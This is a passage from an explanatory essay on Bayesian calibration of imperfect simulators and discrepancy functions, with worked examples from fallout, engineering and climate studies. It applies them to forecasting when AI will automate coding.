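c(x) lists the covariances between δ at the new point and δ at each observed point. If the simulator was too low at nearby points, the added term is positive. Far from the observations, c(x) shrinks towards zero, so the added term fades and the variance returns to σ². The formulas hold for a fixed value of θ. The final prediction averages over the posterior distribution of θ, which adds the remaining parameter uncertainty to its width.

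### Radioactive fallout near Tomsk

Kennedy and O'Hagan tested the method on data from a 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, which released radioactive ruthenium-106. An aerial survey measured the deposit on the ground at 695 places. The simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a simple formula for how a cloud of material spreads downwind and settles. Its variable inputs were the distance downwind and the distance from the plume's centre line.

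The calibration parameters were the logarithms of the total amount released and of the deposition velocity, which sets how fast material settles out of the air. Kennedy and O'Hagan took the prior means from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board and gave each prior a variance of 5, so that one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about nine. The formula takes almost no time to compute, so they did not need an emulator.

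Kennedy and O'Hagan calibrated with 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the measurements and predicted the logarithm of the deposit at 670 other places. They compared three strategies. The first interpolated between the measurements with a Gaussian process, without the plume model. The second used the plume model with the parameter values that fitted best by least squares, without correction. The third was the full method, which used the plume model and a discrepancy function. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the two strategies that used the plume model.

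| Measurements used | Plume model, best fit | Plume model with δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

On this scale, an error of 0.82 means the predicted deposit is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, and an error of 0.42 means a factor of 1.5. Interpolation alone had an error of 0.75 with ten measurements and 0.76 with 15. Combining the plume formula with the measurements roughly halved the error of using either alone.

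Unlike the best fit, the full method includes δ and averages over the parameters. The averaging is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because δ can move the plume sideways or make it lopsided, which changing the amount released or the settling speed cannot do.

The stated uncertainties were worse than the predictions. In the paper's plot for 25 measurements, the full method's largest errors are about six times the standard deviation it gave for them. If the errors were normally distributed, hardly any of the 670 should exceed three standard deviations. With interpolation alone, the largest errors were about ten times the stated standard deviation. The test was also favourable, because the 670 places lay in the same surveyed area as the measurements, so δ mostly had to fill gaps between known points.

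### One update by hand

The same calculation can be done by hand for the model of coding uplift, using illustrative numbers. Seven months after August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months implies 7/5 = 1.4 doublings of the gain, or an uplift of 3.6x. If a survey at that point finds 5x, which is 2.0 doublings, the residual is 0.6 doublings.

The trend may be steeper than the forecaster thought, the model may be wrong in a way that δ describes, or the survey may have overstated the uplift. A standard deviation of 0.3 for the logarithm of d, as before, makes the line's height at seven months uncertain by about 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 doublings. Let δ and the survey error have standard deviations of 0.42 at that date too. If all three have bell-shaped priors, Bayes' rule divides the residual in proportion to their variances:

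share of the slope = 0.6 · v_slope / (v_slope + v_δ + v_error)

The variances are equal, so the slope, the survey error and the discrepancy each get 0.2 doublings. The line now rises by 1.6 doublings in seven months. This shortens the doubling time to 7/1.6 ≈ 4.4 months and the wait for AC from 21.2 months to 4.25 × 4.375 ≈ 18.6 months. Without a discrepancy term, the slope and the survey error would get 0.3 each, the doubling time would be about 4.1 months, and the wait would be about 17.5 months. The table adds two other priors.

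| Prior | Slope's share of the 0.6 | Doubling time (months) | Wait for AC (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, with δ | 0.20 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| No δ | 0.30 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| No δ, slope's standard deviation doubled | 0.48 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| With δ, its standard deviation doubled | 0.10 | 4.7 | 19.8 |

Doubling the slope's standard deviation is parameter inflation. A forecaster who widens the distribution of d to allow for faults in the model also makes d respond more strongly to every surprise, including surprises that those faults cause. The forecaster meant to express less trust in the straight line, but one survey now moves the forecast of AC by more than five months. If the extra width goes into δ instead, d responds less strongly, and the same survey moves the forecast by less than a month and a half.

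The discrepancy also changes near-term predictions. With a length scale of 12 months, nearly all of the 0.2 assigned to δ still applies two months after the survey. The prediction for month nine is 9/4.375 + 0.19 ≈ 2.25 doublings, an uplift of 5.8x, compared with about 5.5x without δ. The version with δ predicts more uplift soon and a later AC because it treats part of the surplus as a departure from the trend that may not last. The 18.6-month wait is calculated from the slope alone. Including the remaining δ would shorten it by about eleven days, but a correction so far from the data is much less reliable than one for month nine.

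If the forecaster repeated the survey a hundred times in month seven and kept finding 2.0 doublings, survey error would average out. Without δ, the uncertainty about the slope would then shrink almost to nothing. With δ, the slope and the discrepancy would still share the 0.6 equally, and the uncertainty about the line's height at seven months would stay at about 0.30 doublings. The method thus avoids the narrowing that undoes parameter inflation as data accumulate, but it leaves uncertain how much of the 0.6 comes from the slope and how much from the discrepancy.

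### What the discrepancy function adds to inflation

Widening a parameter's distribution makes a forecast less certain. A discrepancy function can also make the forecast more accurate, as it did at Tomsk, because the estimated δ shifts the prediction towards the observed data.

The size and sign of the error can also differ from one input to another. Loeppky and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction in which the concentration falls from 5 and levels off at 1.5:

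truth: 1.5 + 3.5 · exp(−1.7x)

simulator: 5 · exp(−τx)

Here x is time and τ is the unknown decay rate. The simulated concentration always falls towards zero, so no value of τ reproduces the plateau, much as no doubling time produces a plateau in uplift. At τ = 1.7, the true decay rate, the simulator is exact at the start, too low by 0.86 at time 0.5 and too low by 1.49 at time 3. A much slower decay rate of 0.4 would match the true concentration at the end, but would give 4.1 at time 0.5, when the true concentration is 3.0.

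Loeppky and colleagues gave the method three noisy measurements at each of 11 times. They tried decay rates τ from 0 to 3, and the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy hardly changed. A poor choice of τ would therefore have had little effect on the predictions, but the data also provided little information about τ.

A discrepancy function can also keep the model's faults from biasing the parameter estimates. If the extra 0.6 doublings in the survey came from a temporary burst and the underlying doubling time is still 5 months, the estimate with δ (4.4 months) is closer than the estimate without it (4.1) or the one after inflation (3.7). If the trend itself has sped up to 2.0 doublings in seven months, the true doubling time is 3.5 months, so the estimate after inflation is the closest and the one with δ is the furthest off. Whether δ reduces bias or slows learning depends on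 how well its prior matches the model's actual faults.

Keeping the two kinds of doubt apart also helps the modellers. O'Hagan thinks the estimate of δ is more useful in the long run for improving the simulator than for correcting its output. For instance, if uplift kept rising above the line just after each new AI system came out, δ would show a series of bumps, and the modellers could look for a cause. A widened distribution of d would not show this pattern.

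### What it needs

The method requires observations of the quantity that the modeller wants to predict, at several values of x. Kennedy and O'Hagan had at least ten for each calibration at Tomsk. Loeppky and colleagues had 120 measured welds, at 12 combinations of settings, for a simulator of spot welding. A forecaster of AC has no observed AC dates, only a few measurements of coding uplift that are hard to compare. A δ fitted to those measurements would correct forecasts of uplift but not the simulator's other outputs, such as revenue or the length of the takeoff.

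The method also requires a prior for δ that the modeller can defend. O'Hagan admits that there is usually very little information about δ, even though it is a very important part of the uncertainty. The emulator is easier to check, because the modeller can run the simulator at new inputs and see whether the outputs fall within the emulator's stated margins, whereas checking δ requires new observations of the real world.

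The forecaster expresses beliefs about the model's faults through the prior's mean, size and length scale. A mean of zero implies that the model is as likely to run too fast as too slow. Lifland, who suspects that modelling training data properly would make AC somewhat later, would have a reason to choose a negative mean for later dates. The length scale is harder to justify. In the example, a length scale of 12 months adds 0.16 doublings to the forecast for month 13, and one of 3 months adds 0.004. Both fit a single survey equally well, so the forecaster would have to choose between them on other grounds.

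## Why can the data not tell a wrong parameter from a wrong model?

In the survey example, the priors divided the surplus between the slope of the trend and the discrepancy function, and repeating the survey in the same month did not help. Surveys in other months need not settle the division either. Let the discrepancy be a straight line of its own, δ(t) = bt. With x₀ = 0, the model of coding uplift becomes

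x(t) = t/d + bt = (1/d + b) · t

Measurements of x(t) determine the sum 1/d + b, but they do not determine d or b separately.

Suppose that for seven months after August 2026 the gain from AI doubles every 3.5 months, and that surveys measure it without error. Uplift reaches 3x halfway through and 5x at the end. The sum 1/d + b must then equal 1/3.5, or 0.286 doublings a month, and many pairs of values meet that condition:

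| Doubling time d (months) | Deviation b (doublings a month) | Doublings by month 7 | Months to AC if uplift returns to the trend t/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.114 | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 0.186 | 2.0 | 42.5 |

Every row fits the seven months of data perfectly. A forecaster who takes d to be 3.5 months expects AC about 15 months after August 2026. One who keeps d at 5 months and treats the faster growth as a temporary deviation expects it after about 21 months. In an intermediate case, growth slows to the 5-month pace but AI keeps its gains, and AC arrives after about 18 months.

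Daniel Kokotajlo faced much the same choice between 3.5 and 5 months, and settled on 5.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. Here the sum 1/d + b is identifiable, but d is not. *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of lecture slides (O'Hagan, 2015), gives the general argument. If r(x) is the real process and η(x, θ) is the simulator's output, then for any parameter value θ, adding δ(x) = r(x) − η(x, θ) to the output matches reality exactly. Unlimited observations would reveal r(x) wherever the modeller can observe it, but θ could still take any value.

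Bayes' rule does give an answer, but part of it always comes from the priors. Suppose the forecaster's prior for 1/d is a bell curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation s_d, and the prior for b is one with mean 0 and standard deviation s_b. Once the surveys have fixed the sum at 0.286,

expected 1/d = 0.2 + 0.086 · s_d² / (s_d² + s_b²)

If the standard deviations s_b and s_d are both 0.06, the expected trend is 0.243 doublings a month, which puts AC at 17.5 months, with an 80% interval of 14 to 23. AC moves to 20.4 months if s_b is three times s_d, and to 15.3 months if s_b is a third of s_d. The number of surveys does not appear in the formula.

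A longer record helps if the forecaster has limited the size of δ in advance. In the earlier example, δ had a standard deviation of 0.42 doublings. If growth continues at the 3.5-month pace, its gap from the 5-month trend reaches 1.3 doublings by month 15. That is about three standard deviations, so a faster trend becomes the more plausible explanation. But if the faster trend is real, AC also arrives in month 15, so the evidence comes too late to help forecast it.

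### A straight line fitted to a curve

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the problem with an invented machine that turns effort x into work y. The simulator is the straight line y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses a growing share of the effort to friction:

true work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

This curve starts with a slope of 0.65, so the true value of β, the efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. But the line with that slope is too high for every x above zero. At x = 4 it gives 2.60, while the true figure is 2.17.

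O'Hagan's slides give the results of fitting the line without a discrepancy function. Each cell shows the estimate of β, with its standard deviation in brackets, for observations spread evenly over a range of x.

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
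| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations up to x = 4, the estimate is more than six standard deviations below the true value of 0.65. With 91 observations between x = 2 and x = 6, it is 17 standard deviations below. More data make the modeller surer of a wrong value, which varies with where the observations lie. The line with slope 0.565 also predicts poorly, giving 0.85 at x = 1.5, where the truth is 0.91, and 3.39 at x = 6, where the truth is 3.00.

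A second example in the slides is closer to an AI forecast, because the modeller wants to predict when something will happen. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator's formula for cooling is slightly wrong. When fitted to 91 temperature readings between times 0.1 and 1, the simulator predicts that the object's temperature will peak at time 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The true peak is at 2.24. Fitting the simulator to readings up to time 4, which include the peak itself, still gives a peak at 2.52, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

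Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a vague discrepancy function, a Gaussian process with mean zero, to the straight line. The posterior for β became much broader and no longer converged on a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. The mean of zero was wrong here because the line with the true slope is always too high.

This version predicted well inside the range of the data, which ran up to x = 4. At x = 1.5 its predictions were accurate and improved with more observations, but at x = 6 more observations did not help. The wide interval at x = 6 still contained the true value, though O'Hagan notes that predictions got worse for larger x.

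In the third version, the modellers used what an engineer would know about friction, namely that losses are negligible at low effort and then grow. They required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and δ to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. They recovered the true β only with realistic priors of this kind.

The cruder discrepancy δ(x) = −cx², with c positive, meets all these conditions and shows why they work. Fitting β and c together by least squares to the true curve between 0 and 4 gives β = 0.642 and a prediction of 2.94 at x = 6. Changing β changes the line's slope at x = 0, but this δ always has zero slope there, so it cannot imitate the change. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data, which the slides call "seriously challenging".

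### The value that the estimate approaches

If θ is not identifiable, it is unclear what the Kennedy-O'Hagan method estimates. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, worked this out for a simplified version of the method. They assumed a fast simulator, observations without error and a Gaussian process with fixed correlations, and estimated θ by maximum likelihood. As the observations fill the range of x, the estimate converges to the θ that minimises the misfit r(x) − η(x, θ), measured by a norm that depends on the prior for δ. This norm is small for functions that the Gaussian process produces easily and very large for functions that oscillate, even if they stay close to zero.

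Tuo and Wu illustrate the consequence with three simulators of the same process. The errors of the first two are smooth, with a typical size of about 3.2. The error of the third oscillates rapidly but is typically only 0.7, and it is smaller than the others' at every point. With 11 observations, the penalty rᵀV⁻¹r is 13 for the first simulator, 58 for the second and 17,979 for the third. The method therefore picks the first, and it made the same choice when the length scale was estimated from the data.

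In the same way, an AI forecasting model that got the long trend right but missed a small jump at each new release could score worse than a model with a large but smooth error. The example exaggerates the danger for survey data, because a modeller who allows for measurement error can attribute small wiggles to noise.

Tuo and Wu propose *L₂ calibration* instead. The modeller first draws a smooth curve through the observations without using the simulator, and then chooses the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to this curve. The target is

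θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (r(x) − η(x, θ))² dx

L₂ calibration usually has a single answer, θ*, and the estimate has been proved to converge to it. For the simple machine, θ* is 0.605, 0.565 or 0.529, depending on the range (bottom row of the table above). L₂ calibration therefore makes the parameter identifiable by redefining it, and the redefined parameter does not equal the machine's actual efficiency, 0.65, for any of these ranges.

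Whether this matters depends on what the parameter is for. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, call the definition perfect for tuning parameters, which have no meaning outside the simulator, but note that it can be far from the true value of a physical parameter. The doubling time d raises this problem because a forecaster dating AC needs the average pace from now until AC arrives, whereas the best fit to the first seven months is the average pace over those months.

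### A discrepancy that cannot imitate the parameter

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, keeps the Bayesian method and changes the prior for δ. Plumlee objects that Kennedy and O'Hagan never formally defined the parameter, which makes its posterior broader than it needs to be. Suppose the modeller defines θ as the best fit in the L₂ sense. Then no small change in θ can improve the fit, so the remaining misfit must satisfy

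∫ δ(x) · ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ dx = 0

Mathematicians say that δ is *orthogonal* to the gradient of the simulator. An ordinary Gaussian process violates this condition, and Plumlee corrects its covariance r(x, x′) to

r_θ(x, x′) = r(x, x′) − h_θ(x)ᵀ H_θ⁻¹ h_θ(x′)

Here h_θ(x) is the covariance between δ(x) and the integral above, and H_θ is the variance of that integral. The subtraction removes the part of δ that a change in the parameters could produce.

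For coding uplift, with 1/d as the parameter, the gradient is t. The condition becomes ∫ t · δ(t) dt = 0 over the seven months, and a linear discrepancy δ(t) = bt meets it only if b is zero. The parameter therefore accounts for the whole observed trend, so d is 3.5 months and AC is 15 months away. The discrepancy can still describe a bend around that trend.

In Plumlee's example, a ball falls under gravity of 10 with a starting velocity of −1, and the simulator ignores air resistance. Over the first unit of time, the simulator matches the real fall better with a gravity of 6 and a starting velocity of −1.5 than with the true values. Those settings are useful for predicting the ball's height during that time, but an engineer who used 6 to predict a fall in a vacuum would be badly wrong. Plumlee accepts this and treats the parameter as a product of nature, the simulator and the chosen measure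 of fit.

### Good predictions from an unidentified parameter

The ambiguity does much less harm inside the range of the data. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) prove for a common family of Gaussian processes that the predictions converge to the true process as observations fill the region, with or without measurement error. Without measurement error, a single bound on the prediction error holds for every allowed value of θ, because δ makes up the difference when θ is wrong.

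They also find that predictions using a calibrated simulator converge no faster than ordinary curve fitting, although the simulator can reduce the error by a constant factor. With enough surveys, a forecaster could estimate coding uplift for a missing month almost equally well with a doubling time of 2.5 months or 10, so an accurate estimate would be no evidence about d, and therefore none about the date of AC.

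### What could separate the two in AI data

Orthogonality is the easiest remedy to apply, because any series of measurements has a best-fitting trend. But the forecaster has to accept that the parameter means the best fit over the months observed. Orthogonality does not address a suspicion that those months were unusual and that the future will differ from them.

Informative priors work if the forecaster knows something about δ that does not come from the data being fitted. Li and Xiong make precise how much they need to know. Their *discrepancy decomposition* splits the gap between reality and the simulator into two parts:

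δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x) · (θ − θ_p)

θ_p is the true parameter value. The function α is the discrepancy that remains at that value, and β(x), which has nothing to do with the machine's efficiency, describes what a wrong θ adds. Li and Xiong prove that θ_p is identifiable if the modeller fixes the average of α in advance, and that it is unidentifiable if the average is unknown. With several parameters, the modeller has to fix one such average for each.

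Without prior information, the suggested assumption is that the discrepancy averages zero. In the method's first test, the truth is 3x plus a sine wave, and the simulator is θx. The method estimated θ at 2.997 from 31 observations, whereas the L₂ target is 2.52. But the assumption was true in this test, because the sine wave averages exactly zero over the range used. In the simple machine, assuming an average of zero over x from 0 to 4 would give β = 0.575, hardly better than fitting the line alone. To get 0.65, the modeller would have to know beforehand that friction reduces the work by 0.15 units on average.

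The AI example depends on the same assumption. If the forecaster sets the average deviation over the seven months to zero, d is 3.5 months and AC is 15 months away, but if the average is 0.3 doublings, d is 5 months and AC is 21 months away. Engineers know that friction and air resistance slow things down, whereas the known omissions in the AI Futures Model bias its forecasts in opposite directions. AI forecasters also cannot adopt the condition that δ is zero at the start, because measurements of today's uplift disagree widely.

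A third possibility is to calibrate against several outputs that depend on the same parameter. In the AI Futures Model, these could be time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. Suppose each shows the same surplus over the 5-month trend, after conversion to the same scale, and each has its own deviation with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the three deviations are independent, they are unlikely to all point the same way, so the share of the surplus attributed to the trend rises from a half to three quarters, and AC moves from 17.5 to 16.1 months.

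In practice the errors are probably related. An unusually strong model like Claude Mythos Preview can raise time horizons, revenue and uplift together. If the three measures share the same error, they contain no more information about d than one measure does. The forecaster also has to know how each output depends on d, and these relationships are known only approximately. Revenue, for example, changes with prices as well as with capability.

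*Modular fitting* means estimating one part of a model from one set of data and not letting other data revise that estimate, as Kennedy and O'Hagan did with their emulator. To fit a calibration parameter this way, the modeller needs a separate measurement that the structural error does not affect, such as a laboratory test of a material. Such measurements do not always exist. In a spot-welding simulator that Tuo and Wu mention, the electrical resistance between the two metal sheets is a calibration parameter because nobody can measure it in the experiments.

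AI forecasters could use modular fitting for today's uplift. A trial that compares programmers working with and without AI measures u₀ directly, provided the participants are typical. No comparable experiment exists for the doubling time d, because every estimate of it comes from the recent history that may be unrepresentative. If the forecaster first fits d to that history and then assigns the remainder to δ, the fit gives 3.5 months and leaves nothing for δ.

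More surveys per date would not show whether the parameter or the model is wrong. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of model discrepancy, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, notes that estimates from an example with only 11 observations are likely to be imprecise without reliable prior information. It contrasts this example with the spot-welding data, which include ten welds at each combination of settings. Such repeats show how much of the scatter is measurement error and make the size and length scale of δ easier to estimate. But they cannot separate δ from the parameter, because both are the same for all ten welds.

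Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, write that existing calibration methods leave the problem of reliable extrapolation largely unaddressed. They add a term to the discrepancy decomposition for effects that are not proportional to the error in θ, and estimate everything together by Bayesian methods. Their model accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the training data. The modeller must still fix the averages of α in advance, with zero as the default.

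### Inflation assigns the whole error to the parameter

Parameter inflation also depends on an assumption about b, even though it leaves only d to estimate. It corresponds to setting s_b = 0 in the formula for the expected trend. The fraction then equals 1, and the seven months of surveys give a clear answer of 0.286 doublings a month, however large s_d was at the start. A forecaster who widened d to allow for errors in the model therefore ends up certain that AC is 14.9 months away.

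The surveys cannot test the assumption that b is zero, because every row of the first table fits them equally well. Similarly, for the simple machine, unlimited data up to x = 4 lead to 0.565 however wide the prior for β is.

The forecaster can also inflate after fitting, by widening the distribution of the trend around 0.286. For the 80% interval to extend to 21 months, the standard deviation has to be 0.067, and the interval then starts at about 11 months. With equal priors for the trend and the deviation, the interval ran from 14 to 23 months. The inflated interval is about as wide, but it is still centred on the 3.5-month pace, and much of the added probability goes to dates earlier than any that a passing deviation would imply.

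Forecasters often move the centre by hand, as Kokotajlo did when he chose 5 months over 3.5. This may well be good judgement. It implies a belief that b is positive, but b is not in the model, so the next refit will omit the adjustment unless someone remembers to make it again.

The objection has some force against discrepancy functions, because a standard deviation of 0.06 for b is as much a guess as zero. If the faster pace is the new trend, zero is the better guess. The practical advantage of the explicit version is that a reader who disagrees about s_b can change it and see AC move between 15 and 20 months.

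## What is a discrepancy term worth when the forecast lies beyond the data?

Surveys of coding uplift can show how far off the straight line has been to date, but a forecaster of AC wants to know how far off it will be later. For the simple machine, more observations up to x = 4 did not improve the prediction at x = 6. An AI forecast goes much further beyond its data than that, and in more than one direction.

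The forecast goes beyond the data in both time and capability. In Kokotajlo's median case, AC arrives 21 months after August 2026, and nobody can yet survey the programmers of 2028. The highest average uplift in a survey so far is 4x, while AC corresponds to about 20x, and nobody has seen a company work at even 10x. A δ fitted to lower uplifts would not account for a bottleneck that appears only once AI writes nearly all the code.

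Some forecasts also concern quantities that nobody has measured, such as the date of superintelligence or the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Waiting narrows the gap in time and capability between the data and the forecast, but it helps much less with estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because we can observe only whether one happened, not how likely it was.

A forecast can be computed in all these cases. The US National Academies note that a statistical model combining simulation output, measurements and expert judgement can make predictions even where there are no physical observations. How much the data influence such a forecast depends on the prior for δ.

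### How quickly a learned correction fades

Suppose the latest survey, in August 2026, had found an uplift of 2.3x instead of 2x, which is 0.4 doublings above the line, and the forecaster is sure that this surplus belongs to δ. A Gaussian process with mean zero carries the surplus forward in proportion to the correlation between δ now and δ later. Many statisticians write the exponent in this correlation as −(t − t′)²/(2ℓ²), which makes a length scale ℓ of 6 months equivalent to one of about 8.5 months in the earlier formula. With ℓ at 6 months, the correlation is 0.88 after three months and 0.14 after a year. After 21 months it is exp(−21²/72), or about 0.2%, so the surplus brings the forecast of AC forward by about three hours.

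This far beyond the data, the learned correction has vanished and only the prior on δ remains. If δ has a standard deviation of 0.42 doublings and the doubling time is exactly 5 months, the 80% interval for AC runs from 18.5 to 24 months, the same interval δ would have given without the survey.

A longer length scale makes the correction last longer. With ℓ at 24 months, 68% of the surplus remains at month 21, and AC moves forward by about six weeks. A record of a year or two contains too few slow swings to show which length scale is right.

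Kersting and Kohler describe a similar default for engineers who have too few measurements to estimate a simulator's error well. They add artificial data points at which the error is zero, which pulls the correction towards zero wherever real data are scarce. This is sensible if the simulator is roughly right in those regions, but they may be where an AI forecaster has most reason to distrust it.

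A forecaster can instead let δ follow a *random walk*, where each month's value is the last one plus a random shock. The surplus of 0.4 doublings then never fades, and AC moves two months closer. The variance of δ grows by the same amount every month. Weather forecasters add process noise at each step, and adding it to the straight line has this same effect because the shocks accumulate. Smyl warns that the size of the shocks is crucial. If they are too small, the forecaster becomes overconfident, and if they are too large, the forecast makes too little use of the simulator.

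The random walk can also apply to the pace of growth, so that the monthly shocks change how fast the gain doubles. The table shows the standard deviation of δ, in doublings, for all three priors. One year after the last survey, it is 0.42 for each.

| Months after last survey | Gaussian process, ℓ = 6 months | Random walk in the level | Random walk in the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
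| 12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 4.6 |

At 5 months per doubling, the last row corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, 5 or 23 months in the date of a milestone expected in five years.

These priors correspond to different beliefs about AI progress. Under the Gaussian process, uplift returns to the straight line in the long run, so an unusually strong system like Claude Mythos Preview raises it only temporarily, and slower progress follows. Under a random walk in the level, the gain from such a system is permanent, but the growth rate doesn't change. A random walk in the growth rate allows lasting changes in the pace of progress, for instance because AI speeds up its own development or because unreliable systems slow it down.

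The choice of model for δ matters most for the plateau, which no doubling time could produce. If uplift reaches 5x in month 10 and stays there until month 60, δ ends ten doublings below the line. That is 24 standard deviations under the Gaussian process and 11 under a random walk in the level, so both give the plateau almost no probability. Under a random walk in the pace, it is about two standard deviations.

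### How climate scientists state a discrepancy for the future

Climate scientists cannot observe the climate of 2100 either. Rougier (2007), in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, treats past and future climate together, as the output of a climate model at its best parameter values plus a discrepancy. For a given parameter value x, the expected future climate has the same form as Kennedy and O'Hagan's prediction at a new point:

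g_f(x) + Σ_fh · (Σ_hh + Σ_e)⁻¹ · (z − g_h(x))

Here g_h and g_f are the model's outputs for the past and the future, and z is the climate record. Σ_hh is the covariance of the past discrepancies, Σ_e is the covariance of the measurement errors, and Σ_fh is the covariance between future and past discrepancies. The record affects the forecast by favouring some parameter values over others, and it shifts the forecast in any other way only if Σ_fh is not zero.

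Suppose a model has been 1.5 °C too cold at some place. Let the discrepancy have a standard deviation of 2 °C in both past and future, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, and let the measurement error be 0.5 °C. The formula then adds 1.1 °C to the forecast, and the standard deviation of the future discrepancy falls from 2 to 1.3 °C. With a correlation of zero, neither the forecast nor the standard deviation changes.

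Rougier explains how a scientist might arrive at such numbers. The scientist is asked how well a model, at its best parameter values, can reproduce today's sea temperature near the Azores. They may think it will do better than ±10 °C but not as well as ±1 °C, and settle on a standard deviation of 2 °C. If a colleague prefers 1.5 °C, Rougier suggests first checking whether the difference changes the conclusions. As for the correlation, climate scientists tend to believe that a model that has been too cold for twenty years will probably stay too cold.

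Engineers have used a similar procedure for an oil reservoir. Rougier reports that statisticians proposed a formula, much like the Gaussian process above, for how errors in predicted well pressures persist over time. The statisticians could show the engineers random draws of the discrepancy, plotted by well and date, and adjust the settings until the draws looked realistic. AI forecasters could do the same with the three priors in the table and would see at once that two of them never produce a plateau.

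The climate record can test the scientist's judgement about past discrepancies. Rougier says that the numbers for future discrepancies, and those that link future to past, cannot be validated directly, although they should be consistent with the numbers for the past. Rougier advises including past quantities that resemble the future ones where possible. For AC, that could mean tracking when AI takes over narrower programming jobs.

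### Imagining a better simulator

Few people have a clear idea of the total gap between a simulator and reality. People often know more about particular improvements to the simulator and what those would change. *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Physical Systems* (Goldstein and Rougier, 2006) builds the discrepancy term from this knowledge.

They start from a contradiction in the usual method, which assumes that δ is independent of the simulator and its best parameter values. Suppose the modellers can imagine a better simulator, make the same assumption about it, and accept that the old simulator adds no information once the better one is known. Then the old simulator provides no information about how the two differ. Modellers usually believe the opposite. A modeller who sees that temperature strongly affects the present simulator's output will expect it to affect the better one's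 output too, though perhaps by a different amount.

Goldstein and Rougier therefore imagine improving the simulator until nobody has any idea how a further improvement would change it. They call the result, f*, the *reified* simulator, and assign an independent discrepancy only to the gap between f* and reality. Modellers don't have to build f*, because they only state their beliefs about how far it differs from the simulator they have. According to the mogp-emulator documentation, this is often far simpler than assessing the whole discrepancy directly.

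Their example is the Atlantic circulation that carries heat from the tropics towards western Europe. They wanted to know how much extra fresh water would shut it down. They ran a simple simulator that divides the Atlantic into four boxes of water 30 times. They then imagined a version with a fifth box for the other oceans, and after that the reified simulator, with further refinements.

For the critical flow of fresh water, their judgements imply a typical difference of 0.033 sverdrups (million cubic metres per second) between the first two simulators and 0.066 between the five-box version and f*. They put the remaining gap between f* and reality at 0.044. After accounting for present-day temperatures, salinity and circulation, they estimated the critical flow at 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.099. The current flow of 0.014 is about 1.1 standard deviations below that estimate. If the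 distribution is normal, there is about a 14% chance that the flow is already past the critical value.

Goldstein and Rougier then halved and doubled each of their judgements. The most influential was how strongly the inputs act in f* compared with the five-box version. Changing it moved the current flow to between 0.6 and 1.4 standard deviations below the critical value, which puts the chance between 8% and 27%. Most other changes had little effect.

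The method also shows which simulator is worth building. Unlimited further runs of the four-box simulator would have reduced the standard deviation by only 2%, whereas building the five-box version and running it often enough would have reduced it by about 10%.

A forecaster can apply the same steps to the date of AC. In the three-parameter model, AC moves by three or four months if each doubling time is 10% shorter or longer than the last, so the first step can be 3 months. If the other steps have the same proportions as in the Atlantic example, they are 6 and 4 months. The total is √(3² + 6² + 4²) ≈ 7.8 months, which gives an 80% interval from 11 to 31 months even if all three parameters are known exactly. Only the 3 months come from a calculation. The 6 months are a guess, and doubling them widens the interval to between 5 and 38 months.

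Goldstein and Rougier concede that modellers cannot even partly validate their uncertainty about the imagined simulators. Modellers can only check whether all their beliefs together agree with the historical record. In the Atlantic example, even that record was indirect, because the "observations" came from CLIMBER-2, a larger climate simulator tuned to the real ocean.

### Predicting something that nobody has measured

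Reification still relies on judgement to link what people have observed to what they want to predict. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) think judgement about the size of an error is not enough. If a modeller adds one discrepancy to the observed outputs and another to the output of interest, data can inform the first but not the second. Even if the modeller could write down the second without data, they could not test it, and Oliver and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use in predictions.

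Their alternative requires a theory that is reliable where the prediction applies. In engineering, this is often a law of physics, combined with less reliable formulas for particular components. They put the error term into those formulas so that it affects both observed and unobserved outputs.

They illustrate this with a mass on a spring, slowed by a fluid-filled damper. The modeller has measured the motion of masses of 1 and 2 and wants to predict the top speed of a mass of 5. Newton's law is not in doubt, but the simulator treats the damping as constant, when it actually changes as the fluid warms.

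If a modeller trusts the simulator and fits it to the measurements for a mass of 1, the fitted simulator gives several of those measurements a credibility of about one in a million or less. The simulator's errors are small, but without an account of them the modeller cannot say how large they will be for a mass of 5.

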